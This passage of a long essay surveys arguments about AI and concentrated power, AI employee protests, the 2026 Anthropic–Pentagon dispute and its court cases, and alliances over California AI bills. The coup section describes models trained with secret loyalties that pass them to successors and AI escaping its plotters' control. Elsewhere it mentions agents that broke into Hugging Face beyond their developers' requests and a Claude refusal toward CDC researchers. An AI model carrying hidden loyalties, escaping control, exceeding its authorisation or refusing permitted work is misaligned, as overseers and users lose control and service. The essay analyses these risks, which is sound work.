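*Gradual Disempowerment* briefly compares states that live on AI revenue to states that live on oil. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine built the whole argument of *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) on this comparison. They thanked David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, for reading their drafts.

They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A state that relies on its citizens' work builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, needs to educate only enough people to extract and sell it. Economists call the poor results of this dependence the resource curse.

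Like oil, AGI takes enormous amounts of money to develop, a few companies and states would control it, and it would bring in revenue without most people's help. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

An invented example shows the incentive. A government raises $100 billion a year, 80% from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on companies. Spending $3 billion a year on better schools would raise wages, and so wage taxes, by 5%. Later, AI does most of the work. Total revenue stays the same, but only 10% comes from wages.

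| Invented example, in billions of dollars | 80% from wages | 10% from wages |
|---|---|---|
| Annual wage taxes | 80 | 10 |
| Extra tax from better schools | 4 | 0.5 |
| Result after paying for the schools | Gain of 1 | Loss of 2.5 |
| Wage taxes lost in a one-month general strike | 6.7 | 0.8 |

The schools pay for themselves in the first case but not in the second. A strike that once cost the government almost 7% of its annual revenue now costs it less than 1%. In the first case, the strike would cost even more than the table shows, because companies that still needed workers would also lose profits.

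However, the government could still afford the schools, and it might pay for them if voters could remove it from office. If AI made the country ten times richer and wages still supplied 10% of revenue, wage taxes would rise to $100 billion and schools at the old price would pay for themselves again. Drago and Laine expect wages to collapse instead. But even in the richer country, a month-long strike would threaten less than 1% of annual revenue, so workers would be better off but would have lost their leverage.

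Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries' tax revenue starts to look more like that of oil states, they think the intelligence curse has begun. In his own version of the essay, *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago put the chance of AGI within 20 years above 90%. He expected the outcome to be settled within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most work.

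The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with an efficient civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine accept this and want countries to strengthen their democracies early, though they doubt that many can match Norway. They also discuss Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned about the same per person from natural resources and had each been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

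One explanation is that some autocrats pay for welfare because they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with advanced AI could detect a revolt early and so would have less to fear. But the contrast suggests that politics can matter as much as the source of a government's money.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* didn't believe the usual account of the resource curse, and some political scientists share that doubt. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that resource wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Others replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries.

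Rich democracies also spend heavily on retired people, who pay little tax on wages but vote in large numbers. This suggests that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs, at least while other people's work still pays for that spending.

The same LessWrong commenter raised a typical safety-camp objection, that AI able to run a whole economy "must already be dangerously capable". Someone who expects such AI to escape control and kill everyone won't worry much about wages. Drago and Laine's argument matters most if researchers solve the control problem at least well enough for owners to keep collecting the revenue.

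*AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same comparison with oil but proposes making AI available to everyone. This would weaken the few companies that control AI, but it might not restore workers' bargaining power, because a person with the same AI as everyone else would still have nothing scarce to sell.

### A coup with fewer accomplices

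Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster and more deliberate way to lose democracy in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to fight for them and then run the country, and those people can refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a would-be ruler could manage with far fewer willing people.

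Davidson and his co-authors identified three main risk factors:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A president, general or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person and never object.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve that person while it appears to serve its users. An army might buy the model without knowing. If AI helps build its own successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.
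- **Exclusive access.** A few people could use the most advanced AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design before anyone else had anything similar. If AI speeds up AI research, their lead might grow very quickly.

Davidson and his co-authors recommended that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that governments accept the same rule in their contracts. Independent auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and tight security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Military AI would have to follow the law, and armies would buy from several suppliers so that no single company could control all their systems. Developers would disclose what their best models can do and share access with several institutions. Davidson's team hoped leaders would agree to this early, while nobody could be sure who would benefit from a coup.

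Their argument depends on AI that is both extremely capable and obedient. Many safety researchers expect capable AI but doubt that it will obey, and if it doesn't, the plotters might lose control of it too. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, thought that an attempted coup would make a takeover by AI much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI with seizing power and could not easily use people to check it. If this is right, preventing coups also reduces the risk that safety researchers have traditionally worried about.

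Another objection is that a coup can already succeed with few active participants. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that plotters win by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. AI may therefore matter less for the coup itself than for the following years, when a regime has to collect taxes, watch its opponents and keep its own officials obedient.

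The safeguards also involve the same trade-off between domination and misuse as the dispute over open weights. Davidson and his co-authors propose sharing with a few trusted institutions, which is a compromise, but somebody would still have to choose the institutions.

### Rules written by developers

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. The document repeats the argument about accomplices. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

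The constitution absolutely bans Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control of society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude should use its judgement and consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

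Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, lists the use of AI to seize power as one of five main dangers. He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, then about other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He ranked AI companies fourth and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile weapons or use their products for propaganda. He also wanted democracies to use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents.

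Amodei's argument was also close to Drago and Laine's. He wrote that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that it may stop working if people lose that leverage. He favoured higher taxes on the rich, and said that Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

A rule against coups gives outsiders a standard for judging a company, and it might stop an ordinary customer or a lone official from using a model to seize power. It is weaker against the people who train the model, because Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and an insider planting a secret loyalty in the model would ignore it. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Training may also fail to make a model follow the rule, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 went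 far beyond what their developers had asked for.

The rule also requires someone to decide what counts as illegitimate. The company first decides this when it writes the constitution, and its model then applies that decision millions of times. An elected government may feel that a private company has taken over a public decision, and this was part of the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

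### The power companies already have

Two months after *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared, the AI Now Institute published *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). Brennan and her colleagues thought the largest technology companies already had far too much power, so they did not expect a future seizure of it. They wrote that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Employers, police, immigration officers and welfare offices use it to judge people, who often don't know that a system has judged them and can't appeal when it is wrong.

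Brennan and colleagues thought this was true "whether or not the technology even works well". They considered AGI a myth that helps companies avoid questions about what they are doing now. Bigger models, which companies present as progress, also benefit the few firms that own the computing power and data. The group of leading firms had barely changed in two years.

They also called the AI industry a bubble, with no profitable uses "on the horizon". That claim looks weaker now. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, according to Sherwood News, though revenue is not profit. Their argument about power doesn't depend on the industry being a bubble. Its owners will have more power if it makes money, and taxpayers who subsidised it may share the losses if it fails.

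The arguments differ on who would gain power and what to do about it:

| | Who gains power | How | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coups | One leader or a small group | Deliberately, perhaps within a few years | Audits, rules built into models, several suppliers |
| The intelligence curse | States and companies that live on AI revenue | By following incentives | Strong democracies, an economy that still needs people's work |
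| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly no human being | By following incentives | Limits on AI's role, better democratic procedures |
| *Artificial Power* | The largest technology companies, already | Through ownership, lobbying and government contracts | Antitrust cases, organised opposition, democratic control |

Brennan and colleagues wanted people to reject the industry's current direction altogether. The government's attempt to make Google sell its Chrome browser encouraged them, but a judge declined to order the sale that September. According to the Social Science Research Council's notice, *Artificial Power*, the report offers strategies to community organisers and the public as well as policymakers. The safeguards against coups, in contrast, mostly require action by AI developers, armies and specialist auditors.

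The two camps did not work together much. *Artificial Power* thanks about 50 contributors, including Gebru, Meredith Whittaker and people from unions and antitrust groups. One contributor worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, but none wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, *Gradual Disempowerment* or *The Intelligence Curse*.

They nevertheless shared one important idea, that people have power partly because others need their cooperation. AI Now wants workers to keep that leverage over employers, and Drago and Laine want citizens to keep it over states. AI Now regards the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff and collected government data in 2025 under Elon Musk's direction, as a worrying power grab by technology oligarchs. The staff cuts could equally worry someone who studies coups, because dismissed officials can no longer refuse illegal orders.

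The two camps disagree about how well existing institutions work. Kulveit and colleagues call today's economies and states "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they add that this doesn't make those institutions just. They want to preserve checks on power that AI Now thinks already fail many people. Anthropic's rule forbids helping someone seize power illegitimately, but AI Now would also object to a company becoming enormously powerful by selling a product that people choose to buy.

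The coup researchers noticed a problem with AI Now's preference for democratic control. If a government takes over the most advanced AI and the systems obey only the president, the technology is no longer privately controlled but may be more dangerous to democracy. Public control would have to include legislators, courts and officials who could refuse the president's orders, much like the divided access that Davidson and his co-authors recommend.

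The two camps therefore agree on part of the problem, most clearly on what happens to people whose work nobody needs. They agree less about coups. A safety researcher might be satisfied if independent auditors found no secret loyalty in a company's models, but AI Now would still ask why that company should run the welfare office.

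## What have employees of AI companies protested against?

AI companies need the engineers who build their systems, which gives those engineers leverage. Since 2018 employees have used it to protest military contracts, their employers' treatment of staff, and the building of more capable systems too fast.

### Google in 2018

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied software and expertise. Most Google employees learned of this early in 2018. That spring about 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology.

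Google answered that the software only flagged images for people to check. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, asked what the protesters would say if it saved hundreds of American lives. Neither reply addressed their main objection, which was to Google helping to wage war at all. More accurate software would only have been more useful for waging war. More than a thousand academics signed a letter supporting the protesters. Lucy Suchman, who had led CPSR's early discussions about whether to argue from morality or from reliability, co-wrote it.

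About a dozen employees resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract after it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for more sensitive government work, and that managers had postponed the feature.

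The employees' protest did not end the work on Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the military, reportedly took over part of it. In February 2025 Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

The largest protest was about power inside Google. In October 2018 *The New York Times* reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, who created the Android phone system, $90 million when he left, despite finding a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. He denied the accusation. On 1 November about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google offices around the world. Their demands included equal pay, a public report on harassment, an employee representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration,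 which required staff to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

Within a week Google ended forced arbitration for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and soon afterwards for employees' other disputes. It did not give employees a seat on the board, which would have let them influence later decisions, including those about military contracts. Two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, said that managers had retaliated against them. Google denied it, and both women left in 2019.

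### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract in 2021 to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, under the name Project Nimbus. Hundreds of their employees objected that year in an anonymous letter. They feared that the technology would help Israel watch Palestinians and take their land. The campaign grew after the war in Gaza began, and on 16 April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of Google's cloud chief.

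Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, some of whom said they had only been standing nearby. Google said the protesters had blocked colleagues from working and Nimbus was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". *Time* had reported days earlier that Israel's defence ministry was a Google Cloud customer. Pichai told staff that Google was a business, not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

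An employer can reasonably punish people for occupying an office, but that doesn't resolve the question about the contract, and the contract continued. Google may have had little freedom to end it. Israeli officials had said in 2021 that its terms prevented the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott or refusing to serve particular government bodies. Israel had therefore already secured much of what the Pentagon later demanded from Anthropic.

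### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, seven weeks after the sit-ins, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six of those stayed anonymous. The signatories feared harms ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They argued that ordinary laws protect whistleblowers who report crimes, but that much of what worried them was legal.

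They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and freedom to speak publicly if that failed. They also asked companies not to use contracts to stop former staff from criticizing them. They did not ask the companies to stop building anything. They were mostly safety researchers, but their protest was partly a power critique, because they wrote that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

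They had gained good evidence in May, when *Vox* revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million. After the story appeared, but before the letter was published, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and never would, and it released most former staff from the promise. In 2025 California met part of the letter's demands by passing a law that protects employees of the leading developers when they report catastrophic risks.

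### Asking the industry to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies about the speed of progress across the industry, appeared in July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatories. One employer can change a contract or a clause more easily than it can change the pace of the whole industry.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to NDTV, he left before his Anthropic shares vested. NPR reported that his accusation prompted Dario Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Amodei's essay on pacing came out four days later but relied mainly on other evidence. Coxon probably did more to draw attention to the argument than to persuade Amodei of it.

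NPR reports that administration officials stepped up their criticism of effective altruism after the resignation, and quotes a Defense Department post that began "Americanism, not effective altruism". By then the department had been fighting Anthropic for more than six months.

### Anthropic's two refusals

This fight was between a company and its customer rather than its employees, but it raised the same questions. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, at first through Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. But the company had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see what the military did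 with Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable". But he said that other suppliers did not raise them and that no supplier would ever have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

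Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. This is a power critique, and better software would increase the danger.

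He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement, might one day be critical to national defence. But he said current AI was "simply not reliable enough" for them, and he had offered to help the Pentagon improve it. He also said such weapons needed proper oversight because they could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops.

The reasons overlapped more in the negotiations and in court. There, Anthropic also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for surveillance, because it might accidentally break privacy law by gathering more information about Americans than its user intended. In January Amodei had told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models behaved and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. A supplier can speak with authority about its own product's faults, much as CPSR's members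 could when they spoke as computer scientists, but it is easier to challenge when it calls a lawful policy undemocratic. If Anthropic had objected only to Claude's mistakes, though, it would have had to drop its objection once Claude collected exactly what officials asked for.

### The punishment

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In his statement, reprinted in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, he wrote that the president and the people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". The 2023 pause letter had included nearly the same argument about AI laboratories. The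 government and Anthropic were each making a power critique of the other.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The wording OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and tied its limits on weapons largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. By July the company was describing the limits more strongly, saying that its contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding, though much depends on who decides whether a particular use breaks the contract.

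After receiving formal notice, Amodei promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order and one of the designations on 26 March. Her order (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. In Washington, an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The United States was by then at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference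 in how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The government had justified the designation with a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery, which the government later dropped. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining complaint was that it could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had just threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, and that officials had kept negotiating afterwards.

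The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore thought the Pentagon did not have to show bad intent. It accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but found that the failed negotiations had caused the designation, rather than the statements. Both courts were looking at much the same events, so their findings on the cause are hard to reconcile.

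Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate in battle. The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The claim about the military operation is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, unless the company had only answered a hypothetical question.

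According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. This reasoning could also affect other AI companies, because researchers who worry about coups want models trained to refuse illegal orders, and a future defence secretary might call that training a supply chain risk.

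On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one probably would, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the end of November, the California designation was void and the Washington one was still in force.

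### The government's case

Lin's ruling shows that the government handled the matter badly, but the government also had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they may do with it. Government lawyers added that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware. This is also an argument about reliability, and it gives the military a reason to care whether it can trust the people who train the model.

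The argument supports ending the contract, which Amodei had offered to help with, but it does not obviously support barring a company from work throughout the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a haulage contractor that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also be a supply chain risk.

### Why the critiques met

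Before the deadline, several hundred Google employees and dozens at OpenAI supported Anthropic by signing an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their own employers to refuse the same two uses. They warned that the Pentagon was trying to play the companies off against each other, and OpenAI's deal on the night of the deadline suggests they were right. In March, employees of both companies filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. More than 30 signed the one in California, including Jeff Dean, the Google executive who had defended Gebru's departure in 2020.

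Other supporters who filed briefs in the Washington case include retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, technology trade associations, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation alongside the libertarian Cato Institute. Many of them were defending free speech or the rights of contractors, and may have had no view on autonomous weapons.

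Military and surveillance work raises both safety and power concerns because the state can use these systems to kill or imprison people. If a system makes a mistake, an innocent person may suffer, and if it works, officials gain power over everyone they can watch or target. Safety critics and power critics can therefore ask for the same restrictions today. Autonomous weapons also worry researchers who study coups, even if the weapons hit the right targets.

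The agreement is about current systems, though. Anthropic offered to help make autonomous weapons reliable, and it supports the use of AI for foreign intelligence and military planning. Most of the Maven protesters' letter would also apply to Anthropic. A more reliable weapon could satisfy Amodei's stated objection, but it would give people who don't want technology companies in "the business of war" another reason to protest.

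### Do bargaining power and shares explain the results?

| Protest | People involved | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signatories, about 12 resignations | End the contract, never build warfare technology | Contract not renewed; limits on weapons work until 2025 |
| Google walkout, 2018 | About 20,000 | Fair treatment, a seat on the board | End of forced arbitration, no seat |
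| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Hundreds of signatories in 2021, dozens at the sit-ins | End the contract | Contract continued, about 50 dismissals |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 signatories | Freedom to report risks | Partly met by OpenAI beforehand and by a California law |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, 2026 | Hundreds of signatories | Refuse the Pentagon's two uses | OpenAI made a deal, with disputed limits |
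| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | More than 1,100 signatories at launch | Slower progress | Executives' support in September, little binding action |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | One resignation | An end to the race | More public attention |

The protests' results did not depend only on how many people took part. The Maven letter was signed by 4,000 employees, or about one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 people then working for Alphabet, Google's parent company. About 20,000 joined the walkout, but they did not get a say in running the company. Thirteen people helped to change the law on whistleblowers.

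How much a company would lose by giving way explains more. Google said Maven was worth $9 million, and even the $250 million a year reportedly hoped for in some internal emails would have been less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue in 2018. Google also lost little by ending forced arbitration. Slowing AI development, by contrast, would delay the product on which an AI company's whole value depends. But Nimbus was small for Google too, so the size of the loss cannot be the only reason. By 2024 Google was competing hard for government cloud contracts, and a supplier that drops one customer under pressure worries the others.

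The employees' position had also weakened. In 2018 Google was competing for scarce AI specialists, and the nine engineers who refused to build the security feature had skills it urgently needed. After Google cut about 12,000 jobs in early 2023, a threat to leave meant less. Researchers who train the most advanced models are still scarce, which may be why executives answer their letters politely, but the dismissed Nimbus protesters had no comparable leverage.

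High pay and shares can make it easier or harder for employees to protest. Someone with savings can afford to resign, but an employee who will receive shares only by staying has a reason to keep quiet, and slower AI development might make all of that employee's shares worth less. Kokotajlo and Coxon were more believable because they had risked money, but they were unusual, and most people who agree with them may never take that risk.

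The most effective collective action by AI employees came in November 2023, when OpenAI staff threatened to leave and brought Sam Altman back, overruling the board that was supposed to restrain the company. Using their bargaining power this way also served their financial interests, because a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion was in doubt without him.

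## Which alliances have formed over AI laws and elections, and why did they hold or break?

SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, was the first big test of whether safety critics and power critics could support the same law. Two weeks after AI company employees published the letter *A Right to Warn* in June 2024, a legislative committee quoted it at the top of its analysis of the bill.

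### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million of computing to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the version of that June. Before training such a model, a developer would have to secure it, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have to check whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and later pay for outside audits.

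Two other provisions were about power. Developers and the owners of large computing clusters would have to publish their prices and could not restrict access to shut out competitors. The state would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for work that private companies might not support.

Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, came up with the idea for CalCompute. It co-sponsored SB 1047 with the youth organisation Encode Justice and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous supporters' accounts, reports that someone apparently made a deal to put the groups' wish lists into one bill. Others supported the bill for their own reasons. The sponsors' list of supporters, reprinted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, includes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the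 Iron Workers, the National Organization for Women and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies.

| Group | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and campaigners | For | Risk of catastrophe |
| Economic Security California Action | For | Public computing, accountability for large companies |
| Actors' union | For | Jobs, copying of performers' voices |
| Elon Musk's xAI | For | Musk's long-standing fears about AI |
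| Anthropic | Cautiously for, after amendments | Benefits probably greater than costs |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Against | Harm to innovation, preference for federal rules |
| Many investors and start-up founders | Against | Vague duties, legal liability, threat to open models |

More than 130 founders and the incubator Y Combinator warned that the bill's wording could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation bill in California* (2024). Some opponents said it would force developers to put a kill switch in open models, but according to the committee's analysis, the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. Developers of open models still had reason to worry, since they might be liable for what others did with a model after altering it. Under the final version, the duties passed to whoever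 altered a model only if that person spent more than $10 million doing so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

Some power critics thought SB 1047 dealt with the wrong dangers. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* quotes one who said the bill showed that legislators cared too much about existential risk and too little about discrimination. She wanted a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. That year legislators weakened and then shelved another bill, AB 2930, which would have made developers assess whether their systems discriminated. The article doesn't show that SB 1047 caused this, but the contrast annoyed people who had worked on discrimination for years.

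Democrats on the US House science committee also complained that SB 1047 was skewed towards hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, quotes their objection. They may have had other motives too. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed out that Google, which lobbied hard against the bill, was a major donor to several Democratic members of Congress who opposed it.

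Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by about three to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he complained that the bill regulated models by size and ignored whether people used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). This resembled the ethics camp's argument, but it is hard to believe it was his main reason. Transformer reported that the investor Ron Conway, a friend and donor of Newsom's with stakes in several AI companies, had lobbied against the bill, and that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of the governor's confidants.

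The alliance therefore stayed together despite losing, and its members began to sound alike. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability of Big Tech* (2024) lamented the loss of both the safety rules and CalCompute. In a statement on the veto, the Future of Life Institute accused the companies of wanting to be "accountable to no one". The socialist magazine Jacobin took the safety camp's side in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024).

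Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was surprised by the support from socialists. He had assumed that they called safety campaigners industry stooges only to insult them. He now wondered whether they had believed it and had changed their minds after seeing the campaigners fight some of Silicon Valley's billionaires.

The policy writer Dean Ball did not want the alliance to grow. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast associated with effective altruism, had asked whether people worried about existential risk should join unions, actors and AI ethicists in a "popular front" behind one large bill. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball called this an "unholy alliance". He wrote that some of the actors who supported SB 1047 dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and simply liked anything that hurt AI. He feared that safety researchers, most of whom wanted technology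 to advance, would end up in a general campaign against it.

Wiener instead chose a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. It kept CalCompute but dropped most of the liability that companies had fought. Encode and Economic Security California Action again sponsored the bill together.

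### The fight over state laws

In 2024, OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate the most advanced models. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. This is a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Trump administration, large technology companies and accelerationist investors supported the ban because they did not want fifty sets of rules.

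The alliance against the ban was much broader than the one behind SB 1047. It included safety groups, Dario Amodei, ethics groups such as the AI Now Institute, unions, child-safety campaigners, musicians, Steve Bannon, and state attorneys general and governors from both parties. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state had a law against copying singers' voices without permission, first agreed to a five-year version with exceptions. A day later she changed her mind and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

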